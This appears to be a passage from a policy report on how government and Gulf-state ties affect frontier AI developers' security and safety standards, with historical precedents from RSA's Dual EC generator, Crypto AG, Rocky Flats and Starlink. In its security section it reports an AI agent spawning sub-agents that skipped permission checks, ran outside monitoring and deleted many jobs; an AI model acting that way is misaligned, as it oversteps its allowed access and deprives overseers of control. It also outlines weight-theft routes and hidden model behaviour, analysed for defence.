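The discount may arise because governments push companies towards political goals, or because the funds are so anxious to avoid a political row that they leave bad managers alone. It was bigger when funds under tight government control bought large stakes, and when a fund took a board seat. It was smaller for funds with more independence, such as Norway's. That pattern fits political interference better than passivity, although the study did not cover what the funds said to managers.

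*Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) found that funds from autocracies can reduce the discount by staying passive, for example by buying small stakes without control, though they do this less often than funds from democracies. MGX's stake in Anthropic looks passive. It is roughly 2%, whereas the median stake in the research covered by the review was about 20%. If these results carry over to AI, Gulf investment at its present scale poses little risk to shareholders.

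Share-price studies are much weaker evidence about safety, because a share price reflects expected profit. If a fund persuaded a developer to skip a month of testing, the shares might well rise, and the fund's influence would look good in such a study. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares. Traders also cannot react to private conversations they don't know about. And these studies cover companies that were already listed, whereas the Gulf funds bought most of their stakes in AI developers before the developers had a public share price.

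## Security practice: what state ties protect and what they expose

A claim that a developer's models are secure means little unless it specifies the attacker, because protections that defeat a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence agency. Defence work can teach a developer how governments guard their own secrets, while ties to Gulf states may give a foreign government new ways to get past the developer's protections.

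### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights after interviewing more than thirty security and AI experts. Each level adds measures to those of the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
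| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few people with access to weights, several approvals for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a security team of about 100, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, armed guards, eight independent layers of defence |

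The top two levels differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to getting the weights. A leading state can carry out more than a hundred fourth-level operations a year, but it reserves its best people and tools for a handful of targets.

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and one version of the fifth level lets no more than 50 gigabytes leave the isolated network each month. At that rate, a thief who had got past every other protection would need 20 months to remove one terabyte.

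RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones, which are therefore informed guesses about what would work. Some thought third-level measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most determined states.

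Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is protected against these attackers. That is believable about Anthropic itself, but the company can't have inspected its rivals' defences.

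The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also estimates that frontier companies are at roughly RAND's third security level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers promise in their safety policies to protect weights from more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. However, Anthropic's policy recommends the fourth level only for the industry as a whole.

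The problem is also getting harder. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. Developers may now need third-level protections to stop a gang that second-level ones would have stopped in 2024.

### What defence work adds

RAND borrowed many of its measures from government standards. The third level requires the controls that American contractors use to protect sensitive but unclassified information. The fourth matches FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for unclassified federal cloud services, and the fifth requires protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. A developer has to learn many of these measures to do classified work.

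Classified work also requires staff to undergo background investigations and officials to inspect and approve the buildings where it is done. Contractors must run programmes to detect insiders who might leak or steal. Officials can tell cleared employees about foreign hacking campaigns that they couldn't describe to anyone else. This information may be the most valuable addition, because a company can't buy it.

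A company could copy most of the other measures without a defence contract. RAND says a developer aiming for the fifth level needs equivalent protection but not government accreditation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into data-centre requirements, cites the government's published rules for secret facilities and for shielding equipment against electronic eavesdropping. An essay published by IFP proposes a national effort to reach the fifth level, which would be another way for the government to help.

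Government security methods also fail. One of RAND's experts said that secret networks meant to be cut off from the internet accidentally communicated with it about 300 times a year. American intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools.

### Whether the whole company benefits

Defence security rules mostly protect the government's information. They apply to the systems, rooms and people that handle it, so a developer can secure its classified work very well and still store the weights of its commercial models much less securely.

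A thief who wants a model's capabilities will target the copy that is easiest to steal. RAND warns that weights remain exposed if less secure copies exist, however good the main system's security is. Putting a model on Pentagon machines protects that copy well, but it leaves the commercial copies no safer and adds another copy to guard.

Anthropic's record suggests that the benefits of state ties spread only partly. In May 2025, two months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic narrowed its security standard on insiders. The change excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves and all state-compromised insiders, meaning employees who work for a foreign government or under pressure from one. According to Anthropic, the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders.

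Later incidents happened outside the classified systems. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key for several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody reached the weights.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company learned of them only because of the deletions.

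Anthropic might have had more of these incidents without its defence work, so they don't show that the work was useless. Security staff can apply what they learn from classified work elsewhere, and executives who have attended a counterintelligence briefing may approve bigger security budgets. But there is no public evidence of how large this effect is. The Pentagon could make the benefit more certain by requiring suppliers to protect the weights of their commercial models too, though this would slow them down somewhat.

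### Buying shares and hosting machines

Selling shares to a Gulf fund and running models in a Gulf data centre carry quite different risks.

| Risk | Small shareholder | Data-centre host |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No access from shares alone | Physical access to machines that hold them |
| Learning research secrets | Possible through briefings or visits | Possible through work with the developer's engineers |
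| Recruiting staff | Possible, but the state needs no shares to try | Possible, including among local staff |
| Seizing or switching off machines | No | Yes, if the host or its government chooses |
| Attack by a third country | Little direct effect | Damage and outages |

The shareholder's main opportunity is to learn how the developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Hardware limits on outgoing data won't stop such leaks. An investor that receives only financial accounts poses a small risk, but the risk grows if it tours the research floor or gets briefings on the next model.

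An investor can also use its position to arrange access that looks legitimate. RAND gives the example of an investor who encourages the company to collaborate with another institution, perhaps by using that institution's software. RAND therefore recommends vetting investors at its fourth security level, and suggests the Pentagon's foreign-ownership rules as a guide. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so he could propose such a collaboration, but there is no public evidence that MGX has used its shares to get technical information from any developer.

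Most of the physical risk comes from hosting, because a developer has to load the model's weights onto a data centre's machines to answer users' requests from there. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but ordinary chips must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the data protected while the chip works on it and releasing the key only to approved code. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, although in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. Someone with physical access to a machine and plenty of time can also attack the hardware, for example by freezing its memory to recover a key.

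American hosts pose some of the same risk. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres for Anthropic. In Abu Dhabi, however, G42's chairman is also the national security adviser. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil. It doesn't name the UAE, and the warning could apply to many governments. In an extreme case, a state can send troops to break into data centres, as Myanmar's army did during the 2021 coup.

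### Saudi agents at Twitter

In the best-known case of a Gulf state infiltrating an American technology company, US prosecutors alleged in 2019 that Saudi officials had recruited two Twitter employees. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed relations with prominent Middle Eastern users, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before he could face trial. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

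The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company, Kingdom Holding, owned about 5% of Twitter at the time, but nothing in the public case suggests that he or his shares played any part. The prosecutors' account makes sense without the shares, because Alzabarah could reach the data as an employee and Abouammo's job put him in touch with influential Saudis. Prince Alwaleed was also a private investor, and the Saudi government detained him in 2017.

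The shareholding therefore probably didn't matter, and forbidding it would not have stopped the plot. Twitter would have done better to limit which employees could see private data and to investigate unusual searches sooner. A developer that turns down Gulf investment still has to guard against Gulf states, or any other capable state, recruiting its employees as spies.

Ordinary business contact may give an intelligence recruiter more opportunities than owning shares in a developer does. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi, for example, will bring its staff into regular contact with officials there. Most of this contact is harmless, but RAND notes that a recruiter need not reveal which government he works for and can invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs.

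Model weights are harder for an employee to steal than Twitter's user data, because he can't read them out as he might a phone number. Research secrets are easier to take than weights. An engineer in Alzabarah's position at an AI company would be a state-compromised insider, a kind of threat that Anthropic excluded from its security standard in 2025.

### Microsoft, G42 and China

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Unlike MGX's investments, this deal had an American company buying into an Abu Dhabi one, partly to reassure Washington about what G42 would do with American technology.

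The two companies also signed what they called a binding assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments. It committed them to rules on security, responsible use of AI and compliance with trade law. The agreement can be useful because Microsoft can watch its partner more closely than an export official can, and can withhold technology if it finds a problem. But Microsoft also makes money from the partnership, so it has a reason to overlook small breaches.

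US officials wanted reassurance because of G42's history with China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. He alleged that the company had worked with Chinese firms including Huawei, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to companies that supported China's military. G42 denied the allegations. It had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and in February it said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

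Gallagher's public case rested mainly on business links, which don't prove that an American chip or model reached China. G42 responded by selling shares and replacing equipment. Those steps reduce the opportunities for a future leak, but they don't show what happened earlier.

Technology could reach China from a Gulf data centre if somebody shipped the chips there, a Chinese company rented time on them through an intermediary, or a thief copied the model weights. Counting the chips would reveal only the first. Officials would need to know who the customers are to detect the second, and preventing the third depends on how well the site protects the weights.

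### Stargate UAE and its export conditions

G42 is leading a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. The first part, Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion and use one gigawatt of power. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American chips, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

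The US government at first kept tight control of the chips. Its first licences under the deal covered machines that American companies would run in the UAE, with none for G42 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). Smith said Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

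Security was still a stated condition of access to chips in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department's promise of continued access "with demonstrable security compliance". American officials also acknowledged G42's progress on what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment.

Then, in July, the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for many buyers. The new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these groups receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

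- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

MGX gets only a promise of favourable treatment when officials review licences for chips going to the UAE. It owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only OpenAI is on the list, so taking Abu Dhabi's money is evidently a separate decision from putting machines there.

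The rule keeps some safeguards. Every end user must be on the approved list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking who will use the goods and for what. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again, which gives the US government some leverage over them. But officials can no longer demand new security measures before each large shipment to an approved buyer. The rule also sets no standard for protecting the weights of the models that will run on the chips.

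The government based the change on much more than security. In the rule, it praises the UAE's export controls but also cites the country's help in the war with Iran and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. G42's place on the list is evidence that Washington trusts the company more than it did in 2024, but weaker evidence that G42's data centres could keep a determined state from accessing a frontier model.

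### Attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. About 60 Amazon services went down or were disrupted (The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and The Straits Times reported that some disruption continued in September.

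State ties may have made Amazon's Gulf facilities more attractive targets. Iran was attacking neighbours that hosted American forces, and confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, although the military has not said whether the strikes affected it.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and claimed to show its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

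The UAE is now revising its plans, according to Reuters' sources. The first phase should go ahead with extra protection, but the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The war also did not seem to be driving companies away by June. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum that month said major firms would not abandon the Gulf.

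A drone strike can interrupt a service without exposing the model's weights, because destroying a server doesn't give anyone a copy of them. Repairs are riskier because, according to RAND, attackers may disrupt an important system in the hope that hurried engineers will connect outside equipment to a network that should stay isolated. Spreading the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one missile. But if every site ran the same model, its weights would be in more buildings with more local staff, and RAND advises keeping copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

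## Precedents in cryptography, nuclear weapons, chips and satellites

Governments paid, owned or depended on technology companies long before frontier AI existed. Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed much of what those governments and companies said in private, while most of the equivalent records for AI developers are still secret. In some of the older cases, a company lowered a standard that other people relied on. In others, the relationship did no visible damage, or the government demanded safer work.

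### RSA Security and the Dual EC generator

RSA Security was one of the most influential companies in computer security, and many other firms built its BSAFE software into their own products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made an algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, the default random-number generator in BSAFE. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Menn relied on two anonymous sources who knew the contract.

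Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and software makes those keys from random numbers. If an outsider can predict the numbers, the encryption usually gives no protection.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number, s. It derives its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Someone who sees an output can work out sQ with a little trial and error, but normally can't calculate sP from it. But whoever chose the points may know a number e for which P = eQ. Multiplying sQ by e then gives sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs.

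*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how this generator became an official standard. The NSA supplied it to NIST, the American standards agency. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked a colleague on the project where Q came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had vetoed another way of generating Q, which would have made a back door much harder to build, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST approved the standard in June 2006, although outside researchers had already shown that the generator's output was biased. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly explained how a back door could work. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

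RSA made Dual EC the default in 2004 and did not tell customers to stop using it until September 2013, after documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had pointed to a deliberate back door. Menn's story about the payment appeared that December.

RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed. It said that the NSA was a trusted partner in 2004, that customers could always choose another generator, and that it relied on NIST's judgement when doubts arose in 2007. It did not say whether it had taken the money. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company, which is consistent with RSA's statement that it trusted the NSA in 2004.

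The denial is much less convincing for the years after 2007. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed out that NIST's approval could explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option but not why it kept it as the default, since NIST recommended no default. RSA seems to have given up its own judgement on the question, even though its customers were paying in large part for that judgement.

RSA can be compared with other companies in a way that is better than any comparison available for AI. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual EC in their products but made other algorithms the default. Microsoft sold to the government too, so government business alone was not enough to make RSA choose Dual EC as its default. The difference seems to have been that RSA was paid specifically for that setting.

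Bloomberg also reported that Juniper Networks, which made firewalls used by major banks and most of the largest telephone companies, had accepted such a condition. A former intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. Juniper added it in 2008, although its engineers knew about the suspected back door and some objected. In 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke in and replaced Q with their own value. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a technical reconstruction by independent researchers, confirmed that this one change was enough to let an eavesdropper decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not announce the breach until December 2015.

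Juniper's position in 2008 resembles an AI developer's today because a defence customer made future business depend on a technical change. But the NSA apparently wanted to read the messages of RSA's and Juniper's other customers, whereas there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has asked a developer to weaken the models the public uses. RSA's division also had far more at stake than Anthropic, for which the Pentagon award was worth less than 1% of revenue.

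Hidden behaviour in an AI model is harder to detect than a back door in a published standard. NIST published Dual EC's design, and outsiders publicly identified the possible back door 14 months after the standard came out. A developer's weights are secret, and even someone who had them could not find a hidden behaviour just by reading them. Juniper's breach also illustrates a risk of training a model to refuse less for government use, because a thief who stole that model would face the same reduced refusals.

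### Crypto AG

The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 for about $5.75 million. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reported that the company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shares that carried no names, and only one member of the company's board knew of the CIA's role. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994, after the Germans decided that the risk of exposure was too great.

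American influence over the company began about twenty years before the purchase. In 1950 William Friedman, an American codebreaker, proposed paying Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, $700,000 to sell only machines that the Americans could read. A committee in Washington rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as though the committee had agreed, and sent the Americans details of his customers and, in 1952, a nearly finished prototype. The two sides later reached an unwritten understanding. A search for contracts or shareholdings in those years would have found very little.

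Crypto's customers relied on it to keep their messages secret. Once the agencies owned the company, they supplied it with weakened algorithms designed to pass the usual statistical tests and to make any flaw a customer found look like an ordinary mistake. By the early 1980s, Crypto machines were the source of more than half of the intelligence gathered by the NSA group responsible for most countries outside Asia and the Soviet bloc.

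Some of Crypto's engineers came close to finding out. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Mengia Caflisch, hired the next year, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. Managers noticed only after fifty machines had been built with the algorithm. They restored the weak version and sold the fifty machines to banks. Google's staff could organise against Project Maven because they knew what it was for, but most of Crypto's engineers had only suspicions.

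Suspicion grew after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992. The Swiss police investigated but could not establish who owned the company. The full story came out only in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters obtained the CIA's own history of the operation.

A parliamentary inquiry then looked at what the Swiss authorities had known. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) gives its main findings in translation. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned the company and had used the weak algorithms to read foreign messages itself. It did not tell the responsible minister until 2019. Swissinfo reported that one member of the inquiry called the eavesdropping a service to the country.

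The inquiry also concluded that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect them and influence their design. Buying from a domestic company was not enough protection, though. Another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the federal government, including the intelligence services. Officials discovered the problem some time between 2002 and 2008 and then fixed it.

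Crypto AG has little in common with the Gulf stakes in AI developers, because its owners had complete control and hid it, whereas MGX announces its investments and has no known control. The more worrying resemblance is that governments buying American models can't see how the models work inside, just as Crypto's customers couldn't check its algorithms, and have to trust a company with close ties to the American state. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto of such ties and never bought from it.

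### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and only the U.S. government could buy the parts. The Department of Energy owned the plant, and Rockwell International, a defence contractor, ran it from 1975 to 1989. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims described the original contract as "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning the government covered Rockwell's costs and paid a set profit on top. From 1979 the profit depended on how officials rated the company's work.

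The government also took on most of the financial risk, according to an official history, *Beyond the Buildings at the place called “Rocky Flats”* (Buffer, 2003). Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government pays the claims if a nuclear contractor's accident harms the public. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces this indemnification to the wartime atomic bomb project. There is a good argument for it, since a company would be reckless to handle plutonium if one accident could bankrupt it. But a contractor that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

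Grand jury testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (1993) suggests how the plant dealt with federal laws on hazardous waste and clean water. A worker repeatedly warned his foreman that blocks of waste mixed with concrete were leaking, and the foreman told him to cap the soft ones with fresh concrete to fool inspectors. When an Energy Department inspector reported the leaks, the plant's manager put up a fence to keep him away. Another worker said that managers threatened her after she talked to the FBI.

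On 6 June 1989 about seventy agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the Rocky Flats plant. The FBI had got in by offering staff a briefing on ecoterrorism, according to *Fifty for 150* (Young, 2026). The investigators worked for the government that owned the plant, but their agencies did not depend on the weapons parts it made.

Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* reported environmentalists' complaints that the fine was less than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the Rocky Flats plant. A congressional panel called the plea deal too lenient, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. In its rebuttal, the Justice Department conceded that it had not handled the case perfectly but blamed the case's complexity, according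 to The Washington Post's *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*.

Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) wanted to go much further and accused the Energy Department, Rockwell and Rockwell's successor, EG&G, of taking part in an "on-going criminal enterprise". The federal prosecutor rejected its report for lack of evidence, so these remained accusations. Lettow, in *Boeing Co. v. United States*, records that the department rewarded Rockwell with a fee of about $2.7 million for a period that officials were assessing just before the raid. Once the investigation had begun, the Energy Secretary's office imposed lower fees than the department's local manager had chosen. A court later ruled that this breached the contract, which gave the decision to the manager (Crowell & Moring's *Award Fee Determination Must Be Made By Designated Official* (2007)).

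People who lived near the plant sued Rockwell and an earlier operator, Dow Chemical, and the case ended in a $375 million settlement in 2016. Under the indemnity, the Treasury reimbursed Dow and Boeing, which had bought Rockwell, for the full amount, according to The Weekly Standard's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*.

Frontier developers, by contrast, own their laboratories, pay their own costs and earn most of their money from other customers. No government is publicly known to have indemnified one of them against harm to the public.

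Government lawyers argued that nobody could enforce the Clean Water Act at a federal plant such as Rocky Flats, which was regulated under the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury’s Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. California's SB 53 similarly excludes risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. In both cases, the government's own work gets less outside scrutiny than similar private work would. Rocky Flats suggests that oversight by the agency buying the product may not make up for the missing scrutiny.

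### When the customer demanded more safety

The Energy Department became stricter after the raid. It suspended plutonium work at Rocky Flats in November 1989 and replaced Rockwell with EG&G. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992) found that the new contractor had set up a process to identify safety and environmental problems and assess their risks. The department's local office had also listed problems that the plant should address before resuming operations. The plant never resumed making weapons parts. But this is a weak counter-example, because the department tightened its standards only after criminal investigators had arrived.

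The US Navy's submarine programme is a better precedent. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded within months by creating SUBSAFE, which requires shipyards to document the materials and workmanship of the parts that keep water out of the hull. Navy auditors check this evidence before they certify a submarine. Since then the Navy has lost only one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified.

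The Navy, like the Energy Department at Rocky Flats, was a single buyer ordering secret equipment. But a badly built submarine can kill the Navy's own sailors, while leaking waste at Rocky Flats mostly threatened workers and neighbours who had no say in the contract. A military customer has a strong reason to insist on safety when a failure would hurt its own people.

This suggests that the Pentagon will care a good deal about whether an AI model misidentifies friendly troops or stops working during a battle. It has less reason to care about harm to other people, such as Americans whose location data an analyst has bought. Military demand could therefore make a model more reliable without helping to preserve the limits that Anthropic wanted to keep.

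### GlobalFoundries

A frontier developer with a small Abu Dhabi shareholder seems much less unusual when compared with GlobalFoundries. In 2015 the American chipmaker took over IBM's factories in New York and Vermont, along with their production of secure chips for the Pentagon. Its founding shareholder is Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that also helped to found MGX. Mubadala held 77% of GlobalFoundries on 31 March 2026, according to PortfolioSavvy, which summarises securities filings.

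In May 2026 Mubadala sold about $1.8 billion of its GlobalFoundries shares (Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026)). It almost certainly kept its majority. To fall to half, it would have had to sell roughly 148 million of the company's approximately 549 million shares, at a price of only about $12 each. GFS Research's *Mubadala*, an investor's analysis of the company, assumed a price of about $60 when it estimated the size of future sales.

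According to the same analysis, Mubadala can nominate most of GlobalFoundries' directors as long as it owns more than half of the shares. GlobalFoundries states that its chief executive, Tim Breen, was once part of Mubadala's senior leadership. Mubadala has full legal control of GlobalFoundries, which no Gulf fund is known to have over a frontier developer.

The Pentagon needs to know that nobody has copied its chip designs or tampered with the chips. When a foreign owner controls a company that does classified work, the usual remedy is a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. The Pentagon also accredits particular factories as trusted suppliers, so it checks where the chips are made as well as who owns the company.

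There is no public sign that Mubadala's ownership has weakened these protections, and the company discloses the tie in its filings. The lack of a scandal is only moderate evidence that the protections work, since the Pentagon would probably not reveal that a chip had been tampered with. But the arrangement has lasted more than a decade, and American officials could have ended it if they had thought it was failing.

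If officials can manage the risk to military secrets when Abu Dhabi owns most of a company, they can probably manage it when an Abu Dhabi fund owns 2%. But we can't infer much from this about a developer's safety commitments, because GlobalFoundries makes chips to its customers' designs and has no policy on how customers may use them. Neither its owner nor the Pentagon had such a policy to object to. A customer can also check a finished chip against its design, but nobody has a full specification of what a language model should do.

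### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX began providing Ukraine with terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in February 2022. The terminals soon became essential to the Ukrainian army, which used them to fly drones and direct artillery. By early 2023 Ukraine had no workable alternative, according to Fortune (2023).

As the supplier, SpaceX set a vague limit on Starlink's use by stating in its terms of service that it was "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry" (Fox Business' *SpaceX limits Ukraine's military use of Starlink satellite business*). SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, accepted ordinary military communications but objected to offensive uses such as controlling attack drones. She acknowledged that the company had not thought much beforehand about how Ukraine might use the service, SpaceNews reported.

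In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to make Starlink available near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. SpaceX also restricted the use of Starlink with drones. Shotwell disclosed the drone restrictions in February 2023, saying that the service was "never intended to be weaponized" (C4ISRNET, 2023). She would not describe the measures SpaceX had taken (KSL's *SpaceX admits limiting internet access for Ukraine's military*).

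In response, the Pentagon agreed in June 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, on terms it did not disclose (Palerm, *SpaceX pentagon contract for Ukraine*, 2023). Fortune (2023) noted that Musk had not been under a military contract when he refused the Crimea request. That September the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, said military planners were reconsidering what future agreements with commercial suppliers should specify about wartime. A second contract, in December 2024, gave 2,500 more of Ukraine's terminals access to Starshield, a more secure military version of the network, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield*, 2024).

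Of these cases, Starlink is the closest to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and it supports the Pentagon's side. Officials had reason to worry that a supplier might restrict its product in the middle of a war, because SpaceX had done it. One executive made that decision during the fighting, so Ukraine's soldiers had no chance to plan around it.

SpaceX, however, could control its satellites day to day, whereas Anthropic had only the limits in its contract and no access to the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The Starlink episode is a good reason to avoid relying on unwritten limits and a single supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for limits it had negotiated openly.

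SpaceX faced nothing like the supply-chain designation. Its restrictions affected a foreign army, not the American one, and the Pentagon depended on the company for much more than service in Ukraine. Both facts probably made retaliation less attractive, and they make it hard to say whether another supplier could have set the same limits and been offered a contract afterwards.

### Secrecy, indemnity, buyers and inspection

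The table can suggest which conditions matter, but not how often state ties weaken standards, because it covers only a few cases and they weren't chosen at random. Most are famous because something went wrong, while thousands of uneventful defence contracts have left no comparable record. There may also be other companies like Crypto AG whose secret has never come out.

| Case | What was secret | Buyers | Who could inspect | Result |
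|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | The payment | Many | Anyone, for the algorithm; nobody outside, for the deal | Weakened |
| Juniper | The contract condition | Many | The same | Weakened |
| Crypto AG | The owners | More than 120 countries | Swiss authorities, for their own machines | Weakened, except for the Swiss |
| Rocky Flats | Much of the site's work | One | Government inspectors, whom managers obstructed | Environmental laws broken |
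| Navy submarines | The designs | One | Navy auditors | Strengthened |
| GlobalFoundries | Military designs | Many | The Pentagon | No known weakening |
| Starlink | Details of the restrictions | Many | Users, who could see when service stopped | Supplier kept a limit, then the government bought its own terms |

Almost all of these cases involved secrecy, including the ones that went well, but who the information was kept from matters more. The Navy hid its submarine designs from other countries but not from its own auditors. RSA's and Juniper's customers did not know about the deals that affected their security, so they could not object or switch to another product.

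Indemnity played a part only at Rocky Flats. It probably made the contractor more careless, but the plant also had one buyer and little outside scrutiny, so the effect of indemnity alone can't be measured. RSA and Crypto AG weakened their products without any known promise that the government would cover the damage.

Having several buyers gave standards only limited protection. Crypto AG had more than 120 government customers, but almost none could check its machines, so they could not protect one another. Revenue from other customers makes it easier for a company to refuse a government, as it did for Anthropic in 2026. But a company that could refuse may still agree, as Juniper did even though its customers included major banks and telephone companies.

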